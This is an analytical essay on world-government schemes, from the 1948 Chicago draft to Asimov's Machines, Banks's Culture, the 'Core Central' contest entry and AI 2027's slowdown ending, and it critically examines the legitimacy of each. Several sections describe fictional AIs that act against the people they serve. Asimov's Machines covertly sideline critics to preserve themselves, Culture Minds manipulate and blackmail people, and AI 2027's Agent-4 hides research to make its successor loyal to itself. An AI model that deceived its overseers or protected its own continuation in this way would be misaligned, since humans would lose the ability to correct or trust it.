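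This country has a good case because the law favours one group of states. A heavy tax on all shipping might hurt it more but would probably stand, since no article protects a state from a costly law that applies to everyone. The country would still face a Supreme Court that includes the President and the Council's chairman. The draft bars them from judging disputes between President and Council and matters that touch their own interests, but not ordinary laws they helped to pass. Still, the country could challenge its ruler before judges from every region with the help of a public advocate, which goes some way towards non-domination.

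### Founding, amendment and refusal

The preamble is ambiguous about who founds the republic. In its wording, "the people of the earth" have agreed on the republic's aims, but "the governments of the nations" have decided to create it and surrender their arms to it. Article 3 then places sovereignty in the people of the world. Governments would therefore create the republic in the people's name, and the people would have a say in founding it only if their governments asked them first. The drafters, eleven of whom signed the text, had no mandate from governments or the people, and they described in the past tense an agreement that nobody had yet made.

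Not everyone under the World Government would be a citizen at first. The declaration of rights distinguishes citizens from anyone who is "a ward and pupil of the World Commonwealth", and the World Government would administer territories that were "still immature for self-government" until it judged them ready. In 1948 European empires still ruled most of Africa. The draft let South Africa's white-minority government choose whether the country joined the African region or another one.

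Several countries could choose which region of the republic to join. Britain could join Europe or the United States, and Pakistan could join any of three regions. But the articles on the republic's powers and institutions give a member state no right to secede, and Article 1 describes the republic as "indivisible and one". A great power that stayed outside would have upset the design, because the members would have had to keep their arms against it, and the republic would have become one side in an arms race. The drafters had set aside a region for Russia and its neighbours, so the plan needed Stalin's agreement.

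The constitution could be amended, but only slowly. Two-thirds of the Council and of the Tribunal would have to recommend a change, and two-thirds of the Convention would then have to approve it in a special session. The first such session would follow the third Convention, six years after the first Convention, and later ones would come every nine years. The first session could not change the regions or their shares of seats, which members would probably most want to change. Later sessions could alter anything, so the constitution would be far from locked in. But neither the Convention nor the voters could put forward an amendment without the support of the Council and the Tribunal.

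### Niebuhr's objection

Reinhold Niebuhr, an American Protestant theologian, thought that a world community had to come before a world government. In "The Illusion of World Government" (*Foreign Affairs*, April 1949), he argued that people cannot create a government by decree, and that a government can do only a little to create the community it needs. In his view, most people obey the law because they feel that they belong together and find it roughly just, which leaves the police to deal with the few who disobey. A government that had to coerce half its people would be fighting a civil war. The thirteen American states could adopt a constitution because they already had a common language and had fought a war together, while the world had little to unite it except trade and fear.

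Richard Fagley had made a similar argument in *World Government vs. World Community* (1946), writing that a world monopoly of power would not bring a just order without a world community of values. Niebuhr had written in *The Nation* that year that much of the enthusiasm for world government was "explicitly anti-Russian", as Lovin recounts in *Grand Illusions and Modest Proposal*. But he did not dismiss the goal. According to Sabella in *The Peril and Promise of World Community*, he thought some attempt to build a global community was all but inevitable.

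Federalists replied that law builds communities as well as depending on them. Many people in 1787 felt more loyalty to Virginia or New York than to the United States, but the union gave them a common government, market and citizenship through which a wider loyalty could grow. The Chicago draft has similar provisions, such as free primary schooling everywhere, freedom to travel, and a common currency and legal language. Federalists also argued that the bomb left no time to wait for a world community to form by itself.

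The reply shows that a government can begin before its community is complete, but not how much community it needs first, which depends on what the government does. States that distrust one another might accept inspectors at their weapons factories, since each gains from the disarmament of the rest. They would need much more trust to let a world council tax them, approve their migration laws and take over their monopolies. Niebuhr's objection is therefore stronger against the Chicago draft than against the limited government that the United World Federalists wanted.

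He allowed one exception, that a tyranny can sometimes impose a government on people who form no community. A superintelligence that did not need its subjects' cooperation could also hold together a world that had never become a community, but its rule would be a tyranny.

### Why the project failed

The draft was well publicized. *Time* reported that the aviator Charles Lindbergh had telephoned Hutchins to ask what world government was, saying he might be for it, and that Hutchins had told him to call back in about two years. The *Saturday Review of Literature* and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reprinted the text, and the committee discussed it in its own monthly, *Common Cause*.

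But no great power wanted to carry out the plan. Bravo traces the quarrel between Washington and Moscow over Poland, Germany and American loans, which began before the committee first met. Each government saw the other's security measures as threats, and neither was likely to hand its weapons to a body that the other might control. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* likewise attributes the campaign's decline to the Cold War, which made it obvious that a true global government was impossible.

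The committee's own members could not agree on the draft. Richard McKeon, the philosopher who chaired the committee, refused to sign the final text, citing philosophical differences. Borgese's 1953 book about the draft, *Foundations of the World Republic*, does not mention him, according to Bravo.

According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, there was no second draft. *Common Cause* ceased publication in 1951, and Hutchins left Chicago for the Ford Foundation that year. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* recounts that Niebuhr came to think a world state was logically necessary around 1960, after the arrival of thermonuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles, but his 1949 argument against founding one still applied.

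## Benevolent machine rule in fiction: Asimov's Machines and Banks's Culture

The Chicago drafters expected human beings to run their world government, so they constrained its offices with courts, vetoes and term limits. In 1950, two years after they published their draft, Isaac Asimov imagined a world federation that leaves its economic decisions to machines designed never to harm people. The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks later imagined a much larger civilisation, the Culture, in which machines do nearly all the governing and people mostly do as they please. Life is good in both worlds, but each writer included characters who object.

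### Four Regions and four Machines

"The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Asimov's *I, Robot*, takes place in 2052, eight years after the Regions of the Earth formed a Federation. The Eastern Region, with its capital in Shanghai, has more than half of the world's 3.3 billion people. The Tropic Region covers most of Africa and Latin America and is growing fast. The Northern Region, which combines North America, the former Soviet Union, Britain and Australia, is still the strongest, though the others are catching up. Europe is the smallest, and its leader calmly describes it as an economic appendage of the North. Each Region has a Vice-Co-ordinator, who serves under the World Co-ordinator, Stephen Byerley. Byerley works with a Congress.

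Each Region also has a Machine, an enormous computer that plans its economy. The Machines cannot force anyone to obey, but managers follow their instructions because the results are good, and famine has disappeared. Byerley says it no longer matters who owns the factories, since any owner would have to run them as the Machines direct. The Vice-Co-ordinator in Shanghai calls his own job a sinecure. People formally govern this world with the Machines as advisers, but the Machines hold de facto authority.

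People trust the Machines because the First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. But they have to take the Machines' obedience to the law on faith. Mathematicians designed an artificial brain, used it to design a more complicated one, and went through ten such steps. The manufacturer's research director admits that no human being could now check the result.

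### How the Machines remove their opponents

Small faults have begun to appear in the economy. World Steel has produced 20,000 tons too much, and a canal in Mexico is two months late. A retelling in Deseret News (2026) describes the Machines as starting to glitch, and at first it looks that way to Byerley too. When he asks a Machine about the steel, it replies, "The matter admits of no explanation."

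Byerley then discovers that several of the people involved belong to the Society for Humanity, a small association of powerful people who resent taking instructions from Machines. He concludes that they are disobeying on purpose to discredit the Machines. He plans to outlaw the Society and to require an oath of non-membership from anyone who applies for an executive or technical post. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, tells him that he has it backwards:

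1. The Machines learn from disobedience. If a manager tends to depart from their instructions, they adjust the instructions so that his departure produces the result they wanted.
2. The members of the Society therefore cannot be causing the faults against the Machines' will. The Machines must intend them.
3. The Machines work for humanity as a whole, so the First Law, as it applies to them, forbids harm to humanity.
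4. Losing the Machines would harm humanity more than anything else. Their first duty is therefore to preserve themselves, and they do so by easing their opponents out of positions of influence.

The harm to each opponent is small. Rama Vrasayana ran an iodine plant until a more efficient one opened in the same city. The Machine would normally have warned him to modernise or merge, but it didn't. He lost the plant and became an engineer at the rival plant, with less pay and responsibility. A Northern company is losing control of its mercury mines in Spain. Francisco Villafranca, the engineer in charge of the canal, resigned after a cave-in that killed nobody.

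### Testing Calvin's defence

Byerley is horrified that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had any, because it was always at the mercy of wars, the climate and economic forces that it didn't understand. She says the Machines understand these forces and may also know what is good for humanity, which people do not. That might be a farming society, a completely urban one or a rigid caste system. Whichever it is, she thinks the Machines should lead people there without telling them, since people would resist the change and the truth would hurt their pride.

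The comparison with the climate leaves out that the Machines dominate people, however kindly they mean it. Unlike a drought, they demote people for opposing them, and the victims never learn that anyone has made a decision about them. People can also fight a drought or a disease, and in the story the Tropics have wiped out the tsetse fly and the malaria mosquito. Nobody can fight the Machines in the same way, because they predict each move and adjust to it.

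Villafranca's case is worse than Calvin admits. When his superiors ran his data through the Machine again, it found him at fault. He insisted that it had given him a different answer the first time and that he had followed it faithfully. If Calvin is right, Villafranca may well have been telling the truth. The Machine would then have arranged a dangerous accident and supplied the only evidence against the man it blamed. He lost his post and his reputation, and he could appeal to no one who was able to check the Machine's answer.

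The Machines also judge their own case. The Society says they are destroying human initiative, and Byerley sees that Calvin's theory would prove the Society right. If the theory is right, the Machines are removing people from influence partly for holding a true belief about the Machines. They justify this by their own estimate that humanity can't do without them. That estimate may be correct, but the Machines would act the same way if it were wrong.

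Calvin admits that her theory is a guess. It is very hard to refute, because it treats every apparent mistake as a hidden success. When Byerley asks how they can take a chance on her being right, she says that they must, and points to the Machine's reply about the steel. She thinks the Machine refused to explain because the explanation would harm humanity. But a Machine that was slowly breaking down could also have delayed the canal and given the same reply.

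Silencing critics could also make the Machines govern less well. Workers in Mexico once stopped work because too few women lived nearby, which nobody had thought to include in the data. Cotton buyers grade a bale by its feel and cannot say exactly what they are feeling, so no Machine can replace them. If the Machines lack a cotton buyer's knowledge, they may also lack some of what people know about their own lives, which they could learn partly through complaints.

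The federation's highest elected office may rest on a deception too. In "Evidence", an earlier story in the book, a political opponent accuses Byerley of being a robot. Byerley wins his first election after punching a heckler, which the First Law would prevent a robot from doing to a human being. Calvin suspects that the heckler was also a robot, which would mean that the voters chose Byerley on the basis of a staged fight. She wouldn't mind having a robot in office, since she thinks it would be the best possible ruler, incapable of tyranny or corruption. She thinks it would even leave office after a decent term, because people would be hurt to learn that a robot had ruled them.

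In *Perfect Servants*, Stoddard (2006) reads "The Evitable Conflict" as a defence of central planning that treats businesspeople who want economic freedom as parasites. He compares it with Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), whose robots have nearly the same instructions as Asimov's: to serve, obey and guard people from harm. Williamson's robots forbid cooking because kitchens contain knives, and novels because the characters are unhappy. When people find this unbearable, the robots operate on their brains. A business owner who refuses to sign his company over to the robots goes bankrupt.

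The comparison is fair. Asimov's robots are gentler, but nothing in the law as Calvin restates it would stop them from going as far as Williamson's if they decided humanity needed it. Stoddard is less convincing when he says Asimov simply accepts this future as desirable. Byerley's last words in the story are "How horrible!", and Calvin's answer begins with "Perhaps". Asimov also didn't assume that good results would win people over. In his 1974 sequel, as TV Tropes' *That Thou Art Mindful of Him* summarises it, the Machines have solved the Earth's ecological crises, but people are even more opposed to robots than before.

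### What the Minds run

Unlike Byerley's voters, who don't know what governs them, everyone in the Culture knows about the Minds, artificial intelligences far beyond human ability. *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994) describes a civilisation of seven or eight humanoid species and their machines. Its thirty trillion people live throughout the galaxy, mostly on Orbitals, artificial rings about three million kilometres across. The Culture shares the galaxy with a few dozen other major civilisations, so it is not a universal government. Within a single Orbital, however, one machine does most of what a government does.

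That machine is the Hub, which is often a Mind. It runs or helps to run the transport, factories and maintenance, and serves as the telephone exchange and library. Every starship has its own Mind, which is to the ship what a brain is to a body. Other AIs design the Minds to want to live, be curious and enjoy thinking. Nobody has to work, and simpler machines without consciousness do the drudgery.

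The Culture has no laws in the ordinary sense. Banks says that it relies on manners, and that people who behave badly stop getting invited to parties. Since anyone can have almost anything, there is little reason to steal. The Culture offers a murderer treatment and assigns him a "slap-drone", a machine that follows him for life to make sure he never kills again. This is humane compared with most prisons, but Banks's essay doesn't mention the court, rules of evidence or advocate that an innocent person would want if everyone believed her guilty.

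Anyone in the Culture may call a vote on any issue at any time. If people in one part of an Orbital want fewer aircraft overhead, one of them can propose a limit. They argue about it over the network, and everyone, human or machine, with a reasonable claim to be affected has one vote. The Hub, or another supervising machine, then usually carries out the decision. The few human officials mostly serve in rotation and act as go-betweens.

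This is more direct democracy than any large state has ever had. It also depends on the Hub's honesty at almost every stage, because the Hub provides much of the information, relays the debate and carries out the result. Banks says that the Culture tries to give people less power the more they want it. That restrains ambitious humans but not a Hub, which has its power whether it wants it or not. If the Hub ignored a vote, the residents would have to ask other Minds for help.

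Humans on a starship have less say, and Banks describes their status as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". He concedes that they can't vote on everything, since the ship is a single mind and body. But even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" to requests such as a detour to watch a supernova.

### The founding and the war vote

In the essay, the Culture began about nine thousand years ago as an alliance of rebel ships and space habitats that wanted to stay independent of the states and companies they had come from. Banks argues that such revolts are easier in space. An army can surround a rebellious town, but a self-sufficient ship can leave, and a ruler who destroys it loses whatever it was producing. The ship's crew must also cooperate closely to survive, and he sums up the result as "socialism within, anarchy without". He says that the founding was more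 troubled than the Culture's later manner would suggest, but he doesn't tell the story.

*The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012), the last Culture novel, tells part of the story of the Culture's founding. *Banks in His Element* (2012) recounts that several humanoid peoples negotiated the union and that one of them, the Gzilt, withdrew at the last moment. The founding involved actual consent, since a people could take part in the talks and still refuse. The Gzilt stayed independent for the next ten thousand years, with technology about as good as the Culture's. According to Fantasy Literature's *The Hydrogen Sonata by Iain M. Banks*, they refused partly because their holy book had correctly predicted many inventions, which made them think they were special. They didn't know that the book's accuracy had an ordinary explanation, so even a free refusal may not be informed. The Gzilt's example also shows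 little about how a weaker people would have fared.

The Culture's most serious vote was on whether to go to war with the Idirans, a species with an expanding religious empire. According to the Culture Wiki, which draws on the appendices to *Consider Phlebas*, the Idirans threatened the Culture's purpose of improving life in less advanced societies more than its survival. Ships and habitats voted separately. The majority went to war for 48 years, while the minority declared itself neutral and became known as the Peace Faction. Much of the faction never rejoined because the Culture would not renounce the future use of force. Long after the war, the faction still had millions of ships, hundreds of Orbitals and entire star systems.

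The Culture let dissenters sit out the war and keep their ships, which few real states would allow a province to do. This respects dissent far better than the Chicago draft, which called its republic indivisible. But only the Culture's own members could vote on the war. One incident in it destroyed two suns and killed the billions of people who lived around them, and the decision affected them more than it did most of the voters.

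In *Excession* (1996), a few Minds secretly help to provoke the Affront, a cruel and aggressive species, into a war that will give the Culture an excuse to subdue it. The public can vote on the war only after these Minds have helped to bring it about.

### How outsiders fare

Contact is the part of the Culture that deals with other civilisations, and Special Circumstances is its secret service. Both usually mean well. In *Look to Windward* (2000), the Culture secretly tries to bring down the caste system of another species, the Chelgrians, but instead sets off a civil war, for which it admits responsibility. As a review in Strange Horizons puts it, neither good intentions nor the Minds' enormous intelligence can guarantee a good result.

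The Chelgrian dead can't enter their heaven, a real place that other Chelgrians maintain with technology, until someone avenges them with an equal number of Culture deaths. So a soldier called Quilan comes to the Orbital of Masaq' to destroy its Hub. According to Asking the Wrong Questions' *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks* (2013), this would kill about a tenth of the inhabitants. Kirkus Reviews' *LOOK TO WINDWARD* puts the population at about 50 billion, so the plotters want some five billion deaths. The plot fails, and the Culture sends a machine to kill its organisers without a trial.

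Banks did not excuse the intervention. In *Look to Windward was published in 2000*, on a website about his books, he says the Culture might plead inexperience with a species descended from predators, but that this is "not good enough". He thought its agents had become too confident and had tried to be too clever.

The Culture might have avoided the disaster by applying its own rule for local votes, under which everyone affected takes part. The Chelgrians had far more at stake in the plan than anyone in the Culture. The lower castes had probably never agreed to the caste system, and its rulers might not have let them vote. This weakens the case for a vote, but it is also a reason to ask the lower castes what help they wanted, which the Culture couldn't do openly while keeping its operation secret.

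### Dependants who are free to leave

Many critics doubt whether the Culture's citizens are free. In *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, published in The New Atlantis, Alan Jacobs calls the Culture's philosophy liberalism on the largest possible scale, but adds that the Minds "govern the worlds" and that this utopia has its dark places. Horza, the main character of *Consider Phlebas*, fights for the Idirans because he can't accept a society that machines run. Bella Caledonia's *Iain Banks & The Culture* (2011) reads the novel as gradually undermining his prejudices until he realises that he chose the wrong side. Even if he did, his objection to machine rule could still be right.

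Fal, a Culture citizen in the same novel, has less hostile doubts. The Minds value her intuition and bring her difficult problems, so she is hardly a pet. They also watch her almost constantly, except when she goes climbing, which she insists on doing alone. Reactor's *The Culture Reread* recounts how she breaks her leg on a mountain and wonders whether the Minds saw it and left her there to convince her that they weren't watching. She has no proof, and she admits that she might have done the same in their place. At the end of Asimov's story, Byerley similarly can't tell whether the Machines are malfunctioning or carrying out a plan.

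The Minds' secrecy is more limited than the Machines'. If Calvin is right, the Machines must hide the most important fact about their government from everyone, because knowing it would make people unhappy. People in the Culture know who runs their world and can discuss it freely, but they may not know when Special Circumstances is using them. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a drone tempts Gurgeh, a famous game player, into cheating and then blackmails him. He agrees to visit an empire that chooses its ruler through a game, and learns only at the end that the Culture sent him there to help bring the empire down.

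Voting also matters more in the Culture than in Asimov's world. Asimov's citizens elect officials who mostly pass on the Machines' advice, and the Machines would presumably undermine the career of a politician who tried to abolish them. The Culture's citizens vote on questions directly and can even refuse to take part in a war, as the Peace Faction did. In both worlds, though, people would struggle to overrule the machines by force, because the machines run everything people would need to try it.

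Defenders of the Minds can argue that such power is safer with them than with people. *The Culture*, an archived encyclopedia article, quotes a commentator who thinks a liberal anarchy is possible only if benign machines hold all the power, because this puts power "beyond corruption". The novels partly support this view, since most Minds have no wish to bully anyone. But a few conspire, and Banks says a small number of the Culture's AIs turn out with personality problems. These AIs may choose redesign, a limited role or a restricted exile. That is a sensible safeguard, but it would mostly fall to other machines to spot a dangerous Mind, because few humans could follow what it was doing.

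A simpler defence is that nobody has to stay. Asimov's dissenters have nowhere on Earth to go, because every Region has its Machine and the four Machines work from one another's results. Banks lets people leave the Culture for another civilisation, but an emigrant loses access to Culture technology. Contact also supervises her arrival, so that she doesn't start with too great an advantage over the locals, and it may interfere later. These conditions protect the locals, since one person with a Culture warship could make herself empress of a backward planet. But they also mean that the government she has left decides what she can take with her and goes on watching her.

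The right to leave is a good answer to the charge that the Culture holds people captive, but a weaker one to the charge that they are dependants, since those who stay still rely on the Minds for nearly everything and children grow up knowing no other life. The Peace Faction left on better terms than an individual can, keeping its ships and habitats, but it also took its Minds, so its members escaped the war without becoming any less dependent on machines. Someone who wanted to live without Minds would need another society to join, and there may be fewer of those as the Culture's influence spreads. In *Why the Culture Wins*, Heath (2017) recalls a friend who compared the Culture to the street dogs of Thailand, where the descendants of any breed released all look the same within a couple of generations.

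## Core Central: a prize-winning future with one governing AI

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, offered prizes for hopeful futures with AGI. Unlike Asimov and Banks, who could invent any world that suited their stories, entrants had to describe one that could plausibly come about by 2045. A joint second prize went to "Core Central", in which every government on Earth comes to work through a single AI system.

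### What the contest asked for

The contest ran from January to June 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the entries reflect what people hoped for then. There were about 150 entries, according to Wagner's *Here are the finalists from FLI’s $100K Worldbuilding Contest*. The ground rules in the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* required each entry to describe a world in 2045 where AGI has existed for at least five years. In that world, the US, the EU and China have kept a "steady, if uneasy, power equilibrium", while India, Africa and South America are rising. There have been no major wars or other global catastrophes, and the world is not dystopian. Each team had to submit a timeline from 2022 onwards, two short stories about a day in 2045, a piece of art, music or video, and short answers to fourteen questions.

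Anthony Aguirre, one of the organisers, explained in the Future of Life Institute's *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) that there would not be "one world government" in 2045. He kept geopolitics close to the present so that entrants could concentrate on AI. He saw some tension between such a powerful technology and a familiar world, and left entrants to resolve it.

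Several commenters on the launch announcement, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, doubted that anyone could, because they expected AGI to upset the balance of power well within five years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, made a broader complaint, comparing the contest to asking in January 2020 for optimistic stories about the coming pandemic. People would have imagined a less infectious virus and better vaccines, he argued, and policies based on their stories would have failed. He wanted entrants to start from realistic conditions and reach a good future through what people did. An organiser agreed that success through human choices was more interesting than success through luck.

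The same complaint applies to legitimacy. An entrant who put an AI in charge could assume that it ruled tolerably well, because the world was not dystopian, and that no country had fought a major war to stop it. The fourteen questions covered how AGI stayed safe, how the world avoided arms races, and who held power in the US, the EU and China. Two asked which human rights had become better respected and which worse, which invited some bad news. But none asked who had founded any global authority, who had agreed to it, or what happened to those who refused. The organisers had little reason to ask, because they had ruled out a world government. Still, FLI hoped the entries would contain ideas for real policies, so the gap matters more than it would in a novel.

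Kokotajlo also asked whether FLI would accept a world in which an AGI held all the real power but left many decisions to the US, the EU and China because people still wanted those governments to matter. This was a loophole, because such a world would have a world government while nominally keeping the required balance. Core Central comes close to this arrangement.

### How one AI reaches every government

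Seven researchers from two centres at the University of Cambridge wrote the entry. One of the centres, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), summarised it under its original title, "Meraki", in CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). Two of the team, John Burden and Henry Shevlin, explained it the following year in an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* podcast. The story goes like this:

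1. Early scares about runaway AI lead to more research on controlling it. From the late 2020s there is far more money for alignment, the work of making AI systems try to do what people want.
2. In about 2040, researchers build an AGI whose design follows the general pattern of connections in the human mind. They can analyse its intentions, including the steps it plans to take towards a goal.
3. Soon afterwards, the AI creates the Preservation and Alignment Organisation, a United Nations agency that monitors the system.
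4. Countries adopt the system because it improves people's lives. By 2043 every government has done so.
5. In 2045 the countries are about to vote on whether to merge into one.

Core Central runs on the largest supercomputer ever built, underground in Marie Byrd Land, a part of Antarctica that no country claims. It directs continental and regional Cores, as well as others for fields such as health and education. Messages take too long to cross the world for Core Central to decide everything, so the Cores act largely on their own. Burden compares them to the arms of an octopus, which do some of the animal's thinking. Most people rarely notice the Cores and deal instead with Avatars, friendly AIs who often have bodies and work as teachers, doctors, therapists and diplomats. The Avatars receive instructions from the Cores.

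The Cores handle much of each region's administration, and governments use the AI to analyse proposed laws. Core Central looks for decisions that are fair to all the countries it serves. According to Burden, it also nudges the world towards greater unity and equality, and some of what it does may be unpopular at first. This amounts to a political programme, and neither Burden nor Shevlin mentions anyone voting for it.

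Burden includes only one such system because two AGIs with slightly different values might fight over how best to help humanity, with people caught in the middle. (Deudney's approach would instead suggest several AIs that restrain one another.) Ordinary chatbots would remain available, but Burden expects technology companies to ask why they can't build an AGI too. He says this would call for "proper outreach". But outreach would not stop a determined company or state, so somebody would also have to ban rival systems and enforce the ban.

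### Joining, voting and refusing

Burden and Shevlin do not say who built Core Central or gave it its task, so it is unclear who founded this authority. Its legitimacy is stronger on consent, because each government decides for itself whether to adopt the system. This is actual consent, which the Chicago drafters could only write into their preamble.

But the governments decide under pressure. Burden says a country with the system would benefit massively while a neighbour without it would not, and a leader would find it hard to refuse. He says he is still unsure how he feels about this disparity in power.

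Suppose a country of six million people is still holding out in 2042. Nobody threatens it, but some of its doctors leave because they can see that hospitals across the border cure more patients. Its exporters lose customers because the surrounding Cores coordinate trade with one another. If the country were only missing out on a benefit, its eventual decision to join would be free enough, but its position is getting worse because the others have joined.

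Burden compares the final merger to the European Union becoming a federation. Norwegians voted against EU membership in 1972 and again in 1994, and Norway still prospered, partly because treaties gave it access to the European market. A country that refused to join Core Central would need something similar, such as a guaranteed right to buy Core Central's medicines and trade with its members. Without that, universal adoption by 2043 is weak evidence of how many countries wanted the system for its own sake.

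By the time of the 2045 vote, the Cores are already at work in every administration. Burden calls the merger "not quite symbolic", since most of the integration has happened by then. Voting late has some merit, because people would know from experience how the system governs, whereas voters on the Chicago draft would have had to judge a document. But Core Central has been nudging people towards unity, so it has helped to form the opinions they would express in the vote. If they voted no, the Cores would presumably remain in every administration.

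Because the timeline stops before the vote, the entry stays within Aguirre's rule against a world government, and the team never had to describe a country that voted no while the others went ahead. The podcast's host, Guillaume Riesen, still introduces Core Central as a world unified under a single government.

Some people in the story oppose integration and want independent local AIs, even if these are less intelligent than the Cores. Burden would like to address their grievances, but he points out that many countries have secessionist movements and calls this one "almost a problem for further down the road". His own case for a single AGI makes the problem more urgent. A local AI good enough to replace the Cores might also be powerful enough to count as a rival, so Core Central would have a reason to stop the separatists just when they were about to succeed.

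Individuals face a milder version of the same pressure. The AI collects a great deal of data about people, and Burden says he assumed while writing that they could opt out. He also suggests that people who opt in might receive more benefits. This hardly matters if the benefit is a better film recommendation, but few people will feel free to opt out if it is an earlier cancer diagnosis.

### An overseer that the AI created

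The entry's most original institution is the Preservation and Alignment Organisation, where about 10,000 human staff work alongside parts of the AI. Its "Alignment Corroboration Officers" check that Core Central takes account of values and cultures from around the world. Asimov's Machines had no such inspectors. Burden expects that if a Core goes wrong, Core Central will remove it as a body would fight a cancer.

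The agency's independence is doubtful, though, because the AI founded it and some of its officers are Avatars, who receive instructions from the Cores they are supposed to check. Human officers appointed by governments, with their own computers and the power to shut down the site in Antarctica, would be a better check.

Even then, the agency might be unable to correct Core Central itself. Burden, who helped design this world as a hopeful one, says the agency can keep the system running but can't be responsible for its initial alignment, because an AI with any goal has an incentive to stop people from changing that goal. If the designers made a mistake in 2040, a later generation might be unable to fix it, a danger known as lock-in.

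Riesen asked what would happen to a Core that developed a harmless new aim, such as composing beautiful music. Burden thought it might be given a different job, but he worried that a Core that could drift from education to gardening might later drift to murder. A central system built on this reasoning could not easily allow variety among its parts, yet the regional Cores are the team's main protection for local differences. Lara Mani, another member, said the team had included these smaller Cores because it worried about imposing one approach on regions with very different needs. They would certainly help deliver different services in different places. But if a region wanted to keep a border that Core Central considered an arbitrary barrier, the region's Core would have to take sides, and nothing in Burden's account suggests that it would side with the region.

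To its credit, the team raises many of these difficulties itself. People in its imagined world argue over whether an AI can measure what makes a life good, and someone leaks personal data for political ends. Burden acknowledges that centralisation could lead to totalitarianism, and hopes that people and the AI would keep each other in check. Shevlin wanted the world to include lasting conflicts over religion, politics and nationality, which he found lacking in simpler science fiction, although he and Burden also took inspiration from Banks's Culture. Mani thought a unified world was a nice goal, but she did not know how realistic it was.

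### Competition and easy exit in two other entries

Jackson Wagner's winning entry relies on competition between governments. Chinese local authorities begin using AI for administration in 2024, and other governments copy the experiments that succeed to avoid falling behind. In the United States, Congress chooses a set of goals, such as longer lives and higher output, and most laws pass automatically if betting markets predict that they will advance those goals. A badly governed country can still learn from a better one. Bostrom thought a bad singleton would remove this corrective, among others.

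Competition does not solve everything in Wagner's story. In 2038, military AIs on both sides of the South China Sea react to one another's movements until the United States and China each believe, for about a day, that the other is invading. The shock leads to the Delhi Accords of 2040, which merge the leading AI projects and suppress advanced research elsewhere. This world therefore also has one final authority over the most dangerous technology, but that authority controls much less else than Core Central does, and Wagner intends it to be provisional. In a comment on the Future of Life Institute announcement, he conceded that he had made the spread of better institutions sound effortless, when it would take a lot of hard work.

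"Digital Nations", a joint third-prize winner by a team in Kenya, makes it easier for people to switch governments. In an episode of the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* podcast, Conrad Whitaker and Tracey Kamande describe a future in which rising seas drive most Tongans from their islands, and the United Nations recognises Tonga as a state without territory, able to issue passports and its own currency. Other communities seek the same status, and people join several nations at once and leave them when they like. Less than a year after the institute announced the winners, Tonga's neighbour Tuvalu revealed plans to become the first digital nation.

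Whitaker thinks people could join and leave a digital nation easily because it would depend less on physical resources than today's states do. For the same reason, leaving would have a limited effect. A Tongan in Nairobi could give up her digital citizenship and still need Kenya's water, hospitals and police. If Core Central ran those services, she would still be living under its rule.

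## AI 2027's hopeful ending and its American-led world government

Kokotajlo had told the contest's organisers that a hopeful future should start from realistic conditions and succeed through what people do. Three years later he helped to write one in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which forecasts month by month how an American company might build superintelligence. In the AI Futures Project's web edition, readers choose between two endings when the story reaches October 2027. In the "race" ending, the company hurries to stay ahead of China, and its AI kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company spends a few months making its AI trustworthy and then goes back to racing. In this ending there is no war, poverty disappears, and around 2030 the world's countries join a single government that the United States controls.

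The AI 2027 team wrote the catastrophic ending first. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast on AI risk, that they then looked for the smallest change to the story that might plausibly lead to an acceptable outcome, rather than setting out to design a world government. They present the result as a forecast and say repeatedly that they don't recommend it. Kokotajlo called it "an incredibly terrifying path for humanity to follow". The same group's later plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, instead recommends a verified slowdown between the US and China, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a critique on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the hopeful ending as full of "wildly optimistic miracles". Even if those miracles happen and the AI turns out loyal, it still matters whom it is loyal to.

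### The Oversight Committee

In autumn 2027, researchers at the fictional company OpenBrain find signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. A whistleblower tells the *New York Times*. The US government then amends its existing contract with OpenBrain and sets up an Oversight Committee of executives and officials, which votes 6–4 to slow down and investigate. The investigators discover that Agent-4 was hiding some of its research so that it could make its successor loyal to itself. Judging by the story's other ending, the vote probably saved humanity. European leaders, India, Israel, Russia and China had all called for a pause, but none has a seat on the Committee.

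In November the President uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the AGI projects of five rival companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 per cent. The rivals' leaders accept this in return for concessions, including a place in the project. The Committee now has five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the President. They have all agreed to the arrangement without consulting anyone else.

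The Committee's power comes from its control of the Spec, the document that sets out the AI's goals and rules. The full Committee must approve any change to the Spec, and according to a note by the AI Futures Project, orders from the Committee outrank orders from the project's leaders. Every member can also read the logs of the other members' conversations with the AI, so nobody can secretly ask it for help in a plot. These checks are sensible, but they protect the members from one another, and people outside the Committee can't read the logs.

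In March 2028 the members discuss whether they could rewrite the Spec to balance everyone's interests equally. They ask whether "everyone" means all humans, only Americans, or a compromise between the members' own opinions, and whether they need safeguards against themselves. They mostly avoid answering these questions because they have more urgent things to do.

Putting off the question in effect settles it, because the AI meanwhile continues to serve the people whose orders rank highest. Superintelligence arrives the next month, in a model called Safer-4. By July, Safer-4 is telling a Chinese AI that it will one day help its American masters fill the universe with "utopian colony worlds populated by Americans and their allies". It is working towards that future even though the Committee never voted for it.

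### The bargain of July 2028

The US government had two earlier chances to make an honest agreement with China. In December 2027, diplomats discussed a pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate. The engineers thought they could verify compliance, but neither government wanted to be seen giving in. In February 2028, an earlier model, Safer-3, offered the President three strategies. One was a compromise that would give each side most of what it wanted, but he chose to try to win outright.

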